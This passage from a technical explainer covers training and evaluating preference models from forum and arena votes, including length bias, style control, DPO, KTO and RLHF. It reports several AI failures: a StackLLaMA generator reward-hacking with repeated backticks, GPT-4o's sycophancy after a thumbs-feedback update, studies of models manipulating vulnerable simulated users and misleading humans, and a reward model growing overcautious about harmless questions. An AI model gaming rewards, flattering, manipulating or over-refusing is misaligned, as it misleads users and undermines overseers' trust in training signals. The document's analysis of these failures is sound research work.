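The largest gains were in mathematics and code, which fits what the 72-billion-parameter model had learned from the forum votes alone. Agreement with arena visitors rose by 1 to 2 points at every model size, even though, before tuning, adding more forum pairs had stopped improving agreement. The model may have learned something about answers in general from the forum votes, but could use it only after seeing examples of the new task.

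Many of the losses are a point or less and could be chance, since each cell comes from one training run. The safety results are less likely to be chance because they fit a pattern from the earlier stage. As training on Stack Exchange continued, WorldPM became too cautious about harmless questions that look dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a game. Forum votes are a poor source for teaching a model to tell such questions from dangerous ones.

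Forum votes also didn't fully replace labelled pairs. The 72-billion-parameter model trained on 15 million forum pairs and 7,000 labelled ones agreed with arena visitors 66.7% of the time. The same language model trained on 800,000 labelled pairs, without the preliminary stage, reached 68.1%.

A team can get much of the benefit with less data. Wang and colleagues started from versions of WorldPM trained on 5, 10 or 15 million pairs and found a substantial gain already at 5 million. With more pairs, accuracy on questions with correct answers kept rising, while the subjective results fluctuated.

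### How strong open preference models are trained now

Most strong open preference models use a different kind of data. The eight models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, released in July 2025, have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and use the standard Bradley–Terry loss. The best averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks. The strongest earlier open model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

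The Skywork team collected 40 million public preference pairs and spent most of its effort checking them. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 in total. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In the last stage, reward models and language models sorted the remaining tens of millions without human help.

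Seven of the eight models learned from the 26 million pairs that were kept. The best one also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Wang and colleagues similarly found that disputed votes could be used for training if their labels were reversed.

Crowd votes make up very little of this collection of 40 million pairs. A language model wrote the prompt, a response or both in more than 99% of the pairs, so pairs of human-written forum answers account for less than 1%. Arena votes compare machine-written answers, so they could be among the 99%. But all the pairs that people had originally labelled went into an early stage with fewer than a million pairs. Even with the 80,000 starting pairs added, human labels of every kind, including paid annotation, cover less than 3% of the collection.

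The team's tests help explain why it didn't just add more votes. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to an early version did not improve on the starting data. Checking by annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses, as an arena visitor does, raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Checking by annotators who also had written criteria, search engines and language models raised it by 3.2 points. These results are evidence for careful checking, but not against crowds as such, since language models had labelled most of the unchecked pairs.

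Checking also improved agreement with the crowd. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on only the 26 million pairs matched Chatbot Arena visitors' choices 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Other preference models can therefore make progress on arena votes even though WorldPM did not.

Other recent work uses much smaller datasets, and mostly the same few:

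- In *RRC* (2026), researchers trained reward models for one pass on HelpSteer3, which has about 40,500 pairs, in batches of 256. *AdaJudge* uses the same dataset and notes that qualified raters labelled it.
- *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a set of 130,000 pairs, mainly from UltraFeedback and an earlier Skywork collection.
- *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) combines 30,000 examples from five datasets to train a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

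*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists the training data of several widely used older models. One, InternLM2-7B-Reward, was trained on more than 2.4 million pairs, some labeled by humans and some produced by AI. Another, INF-ORM, was trained with more weight on pairs in which GPT-4o judged the chosen response to be much better. Forum scores could supply a similar weight without extra labeling, although a large score gap may arise because more people saw one response, not because it was better.

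None of these descriptions lists a forum or an arena as a source, but several of the datasets combine older collections and may contain some crowd votes.

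## Testing what the preference model has learned

The usual measure of a preference model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, such as SteamSHP's 72.8% on SHP. Guessing would give 50%, and the best achievable score is below 100% because a test set also contains bad labels.

### Accuracy when some labels are wrong

Suppose 15% of the test labels are wrong at random. A perfect model disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores 85%. A model that picks the better response 80% of the time matches the label when both are right (0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68) or both are wrong (0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03), so it scores 71%. If $a$ is the model's true accuracy and $e$ is the share of wrong labels, then

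$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The error rate of SHP's labels is unknown, and the estimate of true accuracy depends heavily on it. For a measured accuracy of 72.8%, solving for $a$ gives a true accuracy of 83% if 15% of the labels are wrong and 96% if 25% are wrong.

Disagreement between people also limits accuracy, even if nobody makes a mistake. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats each label as a random draw from the population's preferences. If 73% of people prefer answer A, the best a model can do is always pick A, which matches 73% of individual votes. This limit applies to arena data, where one visitor supplies each label. SHP's labels combine many votes, so they should follow the majority more closely, apart from the effects of herding.

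*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that disagree with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39.0% in Anthropic's HH dataset and 47.8% in SHP. The SHP figure can't be a rate of random errors, because even a perfect model would then score only about 52% on SHP, far below SteamSHP's result. A classifier that does little better than chance would disagree with nearly half of any set of labels, so the figure may reflect a weak classifier more than bad data.

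Many of SHP's labels could still be wrong in a consistent way, for example because voters like jokes. A model that learns a consistent error will score well on test labels that share it, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the labels are good. Random errors in the training data are less worrying. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured.

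Stanford recommends reporting accuracy on SHP as a curve against the score ratio, because strong preferences are easier to predict than weak ones. A single accuracy figure depends on the mix of pairs in the test set. For example, a model that gets 62% of pairs right when the ratio is below 2 and 82% when it is higher would score 72% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 78% if only a fifth of the pairs had a ratio below 2. ComPRed has no pairs with a ratio below 2, so a model will probably score higher on it than on SHP. The curve should also rise with the ratio. If it stays flat, the model may have learned something other than what the voters were rewarding.

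### Checking for a length shortcut

The first check is to compare the model with a rule that always picks the longer response. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) applied this rule to several preference datasets and found that all of them leaned at least slightly towards longer responses. On LitBench's story pairs before balancing, the rule was right 65.25% of the time, so a model that scored 70% on those pairs would have beaten it by less than 5 points. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, found that length alone poorly predicted the chosen response in its data. Because the rule's accuracy varies so much between datasets, it has to be measured on the same test set as the model's.

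A model can beat this rule and still rely heavily on length. To detect this, a developer can split the test pairs by whether people chose the longer or the shorter response. When Wang and colleagues did this for WorldPM, they found that very early in training the model was right on 82% of the pairs where people had chosen the longer response, but on only 57% where they had chosen the shorter one. With more training, the first figure stayed roughly level, while the second rose by about the same number of points each time the amount of training data doubled.

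The two figures needn't end up equal, since pairs with a shorter winner may be harder. A fairer test is whether the model picks the longer response more often than people do. Suppose people chose the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs. With WorldPM's early accuracies, the model would pick the longer response in 49 of those 60 pairs and 17 of the other 40, or 66 in all, exaggerating the voters' preference for longer responses. If its accuracy on those 40 rose to 70%, it would pick the longer response 61 times, close to the voters' 60.

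Wang and colleagues made this comparison with correlations instead of counts. WorldPM's choices on held-out Stack Exchange pairs correlated more strongly with length than the voters' choices did. The model's correlation with length tended to fall as the model and its training data grew. The same happened with Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text, although it correlated less strongly than length with both the voters' and the model's choices.

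### Other communities, other sources and known answers

The next check is to test the model on votes from a community it didn't train on. A general benchmark can't replace this test. Wang and colleagues trained one model only on Stack Overflow and another only on the 170 or so smaller sections. The two models averaged 71.9 and 71.8 over five benchmarks, about the same as the mathematics model. We can't tell from scores this similar whether a model trained on programming votes can predict what cooks will upvote.

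Testing a forum-trained model on another source, such as arena votes, also changes who wrote the responses. The resulting accuracy is hard to interpret alone because some sources are noisier than others, so 65% may be poor on one and close to the highest achievable on another. A useful comparison is the accuracy of a model trained on the source used for testing.

The last check uses questions with verifiable answers, such as those in PPE-Objective, where the chosen response is the correct one. This removes most of the label noise, but length can still predict which answer is correct. In one set of code questions, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.62 between being correct and being longer among answers from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. If the order of the answers was random, a rule that always picked the shorter one would be right about 81% of the time. For the other three models,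 the correlation was between −0.13 and 0.05. The team removed Haiku's answers before testing WorldPM. Trying both length rules, always longer and always shorter, on a benchmark like this before using it would reveal such a bias.

### Separating style from content

Splitting the pairs by length can reveal a shortcut, but not how the model would compare with others if style were taken into account. Style control estimates this with a regression. Wang and colleagues used the same four features as Chatbot Arena: the number of tokens, lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature $k$, they compare the two responses:

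$$z_k = \frac{k_A - k_B}{k_A + k_B}$$

After rescaling these values, they combine them with $D$, the preference model's score for A minus its score for B:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha D + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3 + \beta_4 z_4)}}$$

The regression fits $\alpha$ and the four $\beta$ weights to the labels in the test set. Suppose A has 300 tokens and 3 bold passages, B has 100 tokens and 1 bold passage, and they have the same numbers of lists and headers. The length and bold features are then both 0.5, and the others are 0. If the preference model scores B higher by 0.2, $D$ is −0.2. If we ignore the rescaling and set $\alpha$ to 1, the length weight to 0.6 and the bold weight to 0.2, the sum is −0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2. This gives A a 55% chance of being chosen, even though the preference model scored B higher.

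The positive weights in this example mean that length and bold text raise the preference model's scores less than their effect on voters would justify, while negative weights would mean that they raise the scores too much. The regression corrects for this difference in either case, so two preference models can be compared on what their scores add beyond style.

The correction can change the results considerably. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs, first without WorldPM's forum training and then with it.

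| Test | No style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors (RM-Bench chat) | 51.9 → 65.1 | 78.3 → 82.2 |
| Planted flaws (OffsetBias) | 63.8 → 82.4 | 78.9 → 86.6 |
| Misleading answers (RewardBench) | 62.5 → 74.9 | 81.3 → 84.0 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.1 → 63.8 | 63.3 → 64.9 |

On the three tests with flawed answers, style control removes more than half of the gain from forum votes. Much of that gain apparently came from the model learning to pay less attention to style. The gain on arena votes is small, and style control hardly changes it.

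The corrected accuracies can be misleadingly high because the regression is fitted to the test's own labels. If the correct answers in a test tend to be shorter, the regression will use that pattern, and even a preference model with random scores will appear to do well. A developer should therefore also report the accuracy of a regression that uses only the four style features.

For the versions of WorldPM trained only on forum votes, style control greatly changed the results on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, but barely changed them on the helpfulness labels from HelpSteer2's trained annotators. The effect grew with training as WorldPM became less influenced by style. Length accounted for more of the effect than Markdown did.

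Wang and colleagues suggest that strict quality control kept style from influencing HelpSteer2's labels. The rating form may also have helped, because annotators rated verbosity and complexity separately and could record that an answer was long without raising its helpfulness score. Arena visitors have to express all their judgments in one vote. Style control did change the results for HelpSteer2's verbosity and complexity ratings.

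### Correcting one bias can shift another

The simplest way to remove a length bias is to give less weight to training pairs in which the longer response won. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tried a strong version of this and tested the model on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the more appealing style in "easy" pairs and the less appealing style in "hard" ones. Accuracy rose by 30 points to 72.0% on the hard pairs but fell by 41 points to 46.3% on the easy ones, because the model had replaced its original bias with the opposite one. The experiment was a deliberately crude comparison and the correction wasn't tuned, but the result shows why developers should check accuracy on both easy and hard pairs.

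A correction can also make a different bias worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small generator, with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\text{reward} = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four generators at each setting for 600 steps each. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting a response from 204 tokens to 170 saves 2.7 points of reward. They then tested each generator's knowledge with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended questions from TriviaQA, which also required it to state its confidence.

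| Average of four runs | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the generators also became less accurate on open-ended questions and slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems. The runs without a penalty were as accurate as the original model, so the reward training alone didn't cause the loss of accuracy. Flattery, measured by how often a generator abandoned a correct answer when challenged, didn't change significantly.

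Lamparth and colleagues explain that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and that a length penalty discourages hedging. They didn't directly test whether the generators were rewarded for confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15 points, so the loss of accuracy accounts for most of the growing mismatch. The size of that loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that the confidence bias caused it. It also covers only one generator and one reward model.

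Accuracy on fixed test pairs can't rule out this kind of side effect, even with style control. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases with the same reward, correction and test data, but different starting generators. After training, quality improves in two cases and falls in the other two, and a second bias also shifts in one case of each kind. Yet any score computed from the test data is the same in all four. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

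One published correction estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. In a retest, five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. Across all prompts together, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But choosing between answers to one prompt depends only on differences within that prompt, and there one model's correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23. That model now favoured short answers more strongly than it had favoured long ones. On a set of mathematics problems, another model's choices were correct 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%. A second published correction, which removes information about length from the reward model's internal activity, did better on general prompts and improved the choices of four of the five models.

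Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on bias correction, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without shifting to another trait. They recommend having the corrected model choose between fresh answers, or briefly training a generator, and measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness before and after, with at least two different generators.

### Whether a taste for length is a flaw

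All of these corrections assume that the effect of style is a distortion. That is plausible where readers can't check an answer and take its length as a sign of effort.

But people may also want longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a length correction, but notes that people often favour detailed answers, which are naturally longer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length was more strongly linked to people's choices than any other feature it examined, although its survey of their priorities hadn't asked about length. The link was stronger for long prompts and controversial topics, as one would expect if people want more detail for some questions than for others.

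Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, tried to separate the effects of length and accuracy in about 128,000 Arena votes. An AI model scored the accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. When two responses were equally accurate, one that was longer by one standard deviation won 60% of the time. A response that scored 10 for accuracy beat one that scored 7 in 57% of cases, and a 7 beat a 3 in 73%. Visitors therefore noticed serious errors but cared more about length than about small differences in accuracy. The AI's score may not capture how complete an answer is, so some of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for completeness.

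One arena vote that Wang and colleagues reproduce shows how hard it can be to tell a preference from a mistake. A visitor asked for a concise browser script and voted for a short one that couldn't work instead of a longer one that did. The short script was concise, as requested, but the visitor probably wouldn't have chosen it after trying to run it.

If the aim is to predict votes, a developer should keep the effect of style, because it improves the predictions. If the model will train a generator, it is safer to separate style from content and decide how much length to reward. A more direct test of whether readers prefer length itself would be to shorten winning answers without removing any information and see whether new readers still choose the longer versions.

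Even then, a single correction wouldn't suit everyone. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter responses, 42% prefer responses without tables and 46% dislike emoji.

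## Training a text generator on the preferences

A preference model can score answers but can't write them. The usual way to turn preferences into better answers, described in Lambert's RLHF Book, is to train a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on people's preferences, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Best-of-n sampling skips the optimisation, while DPO and the related method KTO skip the reward model.

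### Picking the best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The generator doesn't change. If one in ten of a generator's answers to the raspberry question suggests a method that works, the chance that at least one of 16 answers does is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. The preference model still has to give a working answer the highest score. If it overrates confident nonsense, a larger n also produces more nonsense that could outscore a working answer.

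Wang and colleagues used this method to test WorldPM. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each prompt in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Versions of WorldPM from different points in its training then picked the best answer to each prompt, and an AI model judged the picks. On Arena-Hard, the 72-billion-parameter version picked clearly better answers than the 7-billion-parameter version, and results kept improving up to about 10 million forum pairs. On AlpacaEval, the larger version did best after 600,000 pairs.

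The instructions to the AI judges probably explain the difference. Arena-Hard's judge must look for helpful, relevant and concise answers. AlpacaEval's judge only has to pick the output people would prefer, and its scores rise with length unless the benchmark corrects for it. WorldPM picked shorter answers as its training went on, which suited only Arena-Hard.

Wang and colleagues also tested the preference models they had tuned on labelled pairs, this time with 64 answers per prompt. Each cell gives two scores, first without WorldPM's forum training and then with it, both after the benchmark's own correction for style or length.

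| Model size and benchmark | 7,000 labelled pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, Arena-Hard | 65.1 → 70.2 | 66.2 → 70.4 | 72.8 → 74.3 |
| 7 billion, AlpacaEval | 40.0 → 42.1 | 44.5 → 46.1 | 46.2 → 46.3 |
| 72 billion, Arena-Hard | 88.5 → 90.5 | 88.8 → 90.7 | 91.1 → 91.8 |
| 72 billion, AlpacaEval | 53.3 → 55.5 | 56.8 → 59.8 | 57.0 → 55.6 |

Forum votes improved the picks in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though they added little when the developers already had 800,000 labelled pairs.

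Best-of-n takes n times as much compute to answer each request. Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning the generator on its own winning answers, a method called rejection sampling.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the generator so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, called GRPO, the generator writes a group of answers to one prompt and the reward model scores each of them. The program then compares each score $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

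$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the answer that scored 3 more likely and the answer that scored 1 less likely, then repeats with new answers. PPO, an older algorithm, trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward instead of using a group average.

Training a generator only to raise the reward model's score leads it to produce text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is $\beta$ times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the generator's answer probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy made before this training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to the copy but limits how much it can raise the score.

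The Qwen team trained QwQ-32B in this way, once with a reward model that started from WorldPM and once with one that didn't.

| Test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (internal) | 60.1 | 62.4 | 2.3 |
| Code (internal) | 56.6 | 64.5 | 7.9 |
| Open questions (internal) | 70.3 | 71.4 | 1.1 |
| Creative writing (internal) | 73.5 | 78.1 | 4.6 |
| Following instructions (internal) | 61.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |
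| Arena-Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 | 2.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 | 0.1 |

Wang and colleagues claim gains of 4% to 8% on their internal tests, but only three of the five gains fall in that range, and the average is 4.2 points. The tests follow Arena-Hard's method, so the gains reflect an AI judge's preferences. Outsiders can't rerun the tests.

The biggest gain was in code, where a preference model is least needed. Wang and colleagues note that developers can now reward code and mathematics with programs that check the answer. They consider preference models essential only for subjective work, where nobody can write such a program.

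### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), after noticing that the reward model can drop out of the mathematics. For any reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best possible generator $\pi^*$ gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy. Solving for the reward gives

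$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. A generator's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the scores in the Bradley–Terry model. If $\Delta$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, then

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta_{\text{chosen}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

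Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the enzyme reply by 2 and lowered that of the dye reply by 1. The generator is now 7.4 times as likely to write the enzyme reply as at the start, and about a third as likely to write the dye reply. The exponent is −0.1 × (2 + 1), or −0.3, so the implied preference for the enzyme reply is 0.57. The loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 before training. The next step pushes the two log-probabilities further apart.

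The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so training can make the preferred reply less likely. If the log-probabilities had fallen by 5 for the preferred reply and 8 for the rejected one, the loss would also be 0.55, even though the generator had become much less likely to write the preferred reply. The lost probability has to go to other text, which nobody has judged. Developers can detect this by tracking the preferred reply's log-probability, and can counter it by adding the ordinary language-modelling loss on that reply.

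Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute than reinforcement learning because it needs no reward model and the generator doesn't have to produce new responses during training. But it learns only from the pairs in the dataset. If Reddit users wrote both responses in a pair, both may be unlike anything the generator would write, and such pairs can't correct mistakes that only the generator makes.

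The choice of data may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes 2024 experiments in which better preference data raised the overall score by 2.9, and replacing DPO with PPO then added 1.2. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter generator brought no reliable further gain.

### KTO and single labels

DPO can't use a thumbs-up on a single answer because there is no second answer to compare it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) solved this in *KTO*, whose name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their method compares each answer's $\Delta$ with a reference point $z$, an estimate of how far the generator has drifted overall:

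$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta - z)}} & \text{if the answer is good} \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(z - \Delta)}} & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

With the same changes as before and $z$ at 0.5, the enzyme reply, labelled good, and the dye reply, labelled bad, each have a loss of 0.46, because one is as far above the reference point as the other is below it. Each label could be used for training without the other reply.

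KTO also differs from DPO when a label strongly contradicts the generator's current probabilities. DPO makes its largest updates on these labels, whereas KTO makes almost none because its curve flattens out. This protects the generator from careless clicks, though it also makes hard but correct examples difficult to learn. People don't use the two labels equally, and some click only to complain. A developer can give extra weight to whichever label is rarer.

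KTO's advantage is smaller for a dataset that already has pairs, because splitting them into single labels loses information.

| Method | What the developer needs | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | A generator and a preference model | Testing a preference model cheaply, or answering a few important requests |
| Reinforcement learning | Both models, a frozen copy and many prompts | Large projects that can check for exploited rewards |
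| DPO | A generator, a frozen copy and pairs | Small teams with good pairs, ideally from a similar generator |
| KTO | A generator, a frozen copy and single labels | Thumbs-up data, or reactions to single messages such as compar:IA's |

### StackLLaMA, from forum votes to a chatbot

In *StackLLaMa*, an early project, Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) used Stack Exchange votes to train LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, to answer questions. They published every stage of the work.

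*StackLLaMA* took its answer pairs from *StackExchange Paired* and scored the answers with Anthropic's logarithmic formula. Before using any votes, it trained LLaMA for a few thousand steps to predict Stack Exchange text, so that the model would already be reasonably good at answering questions.

Memory was a constraint throughout. According to Hugging Face, training the smallest LLaMA in the ordinary way takes at least 70 gigabytes. The team instead stored the original weights in 7 gigabytes and used LoRA, a technique that freezes those weights and trains small add-on layers. The generator and its frozen copy could then share one set of base weights during reinforcement learning.

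The reward model predicted about 67% of held-out pairs correctly. If 15% of the test labels were wrong at random, its true accuracy would be about 74%. Either way, the reward model used to train the generator was often wrong.

The team then ran PPO, and the generator exploited a flaw in the reward model. Stack Exchange answers with blocks of code tend to get more votes, so the reward model had learned to score them higher. In some runs the reward suddenly jumped, and the generator's answers were mostly repetitions of the three backticks that open a code block. The project's guide, *StackLlama*, describes this as fairly rare and recommends the KL penalty as the main defence.

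The program estimated the penalty from the generated text, and the estimate could turn negative if the developers changed how the generator picked words, for instance by forcing a minimum length. Subtracting a negative penalty adds reward, so training could increase the reward by making the estimate more negative. The loss also sometimes spiked for reasons the team didn't fully understand.

The guide lists comparison with other models as the next step for anyone with a real use in mind, so StackLLaMA doesn't establish how much the votes improved the answers. It is still good evidence that a small team could complete the whole process in 2023. Later that year, Hugging Face published a DPO version for Llama 2 that used the same pairs and needed no reward model.

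### Training on Arena data

The largest companies receive far more arena conversations than anyone else, and Singh and colleagues tested how much a company could gain from this data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for 1,300 steps, with 128 examples in each step. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and Cohere's own training data made up the rest.

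GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, which come from Chatbot Arena's visitors. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, which Singh and colleagues highlight as a relative gain of 112%. They interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the copies had learned the arena's test rather than improved in general.

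A company that knows last month's arena prompts can prepare for many of next month's. In a sample of prompts that the arena had sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Some subjects also come up far more than others. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

But MMLU can't answer the question, because it measures whether a model picks the correct option. A model could learn to explain things much more clearly without scoring higher. The first 30% of Arena data produced 19.2 of the 26.4 points. That could mean the copy had quickly learned how to answer open-ended chat requests, which would help on any chatbot site.

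WorldPM's results partly support this more generous reading. Its forum votes contained no arena conversations, yet they improved the smaller preference model's Arena-Hard picks by up to 5 points, so some of what Arena-Hard rewards must be learnable from other data. The two experiments differ too much for us to estimate what share of the 26 points this explains.

The experiment also has less to do with preferences than its name suggests, because Singh and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and no people judged the results. A better test would train one generator on Arena votes and another on votes from elsewhere, then ask new people to compare their answers on three sets of prompts: recent Arena prompts, Arena prompts with no close match in the training data, and prompts from users of another platform, such as compar:IA. If the Arena-trained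 generator's advantage carried over to the compar:IA prompts, it would have learned something about what people like. An advantage on only the first set would mean that it had learned to answer familiar Arena prompts.

### Llama 4's special version for Arena

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta noted in the announcement that the score belonged to an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", which wrote long, chatty answers with plenty of emoji. The version people could download was different, and it placed 32nd when Arena added it.

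Meta described the experimental version as one of several custom variants it had tried. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the company's generative AI work, denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Both statements are compatible with tuning a model to please voters, which doesn't require test questions. Meta hasn't published how it trained the experimental version, so outsiders can't tell whether it trained the model on Arena votes or only used them to choose between variants.

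Style control only moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain a small part of the gap between the versions. The rest could come from tone and emoji, which the correction didn't measure, or from a real difference in quality.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI made a similar mistake that month with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the chatbot praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

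In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had happened. Sycophancy is the field's word for flattery and undue agreement. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

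Suppose, for example, that a candid answer gets 3 points from the main reward and 0 from users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer gets 2 from each. If the thumbs ratings count for a quarter of their value, the candid answer wins by 3 to 2.5. If they count for three quarters, the flattering answer wins by 3.5 to 3. Changing this weight alone makes training push the generator toward flattery instead of candor.

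OpenAI's checks before release depended on approval too. The update did well in offline evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

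OpenAI's account is credible because it is embarrassing to the company, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. We therefore don't know how much of the flattery was caused by user feedback, which was one of the suspected causes.

### Later evidence on flattery and feedback

Later experiments support OpenAI's explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Flattering answers left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, but participants rated those answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Training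 a model on these ratings would therefore have rewarded the flattering answers, even though those answers served participants worse.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used KTO to train text generators on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the generators learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. Manipulable users may be harder to recognise in reality than in simulation, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

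A 2024 study reported that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback taught models to convince people of wrong answers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans* argues that bugs made the training setup unrealistic, and that the study supports only the much weaker claim that a faulty setup might produce a misleading model.

Thumbs ratings from real conversations are mostly consistent with the flattery experiments. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Serious cases were rare, but users gave conversations with the potential for such distortion more thumbs-up than usual. Approval was lower than normal where users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or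 let it make personal decisions for them, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly.

Asking people again after they have tried the advice could therefore catch some of the harm that an immediate vote misses. It wouldn't help when users still believe something false, so a developer also needs factual checks and tests for flattery that don't depend on users' approval.

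## Handling communities that prefer different answers

Suppose 70% of a site's voters belong to a community that prefers answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, and the other 30% belong to one that prefers B by 90 to 10. Out of every 100 votes, B gets 28 from the larger community and 27 from the smaller one, so B wins with 55%. A preference model trained on the pooled votes will score B higher, although most of the larger community preferred A.

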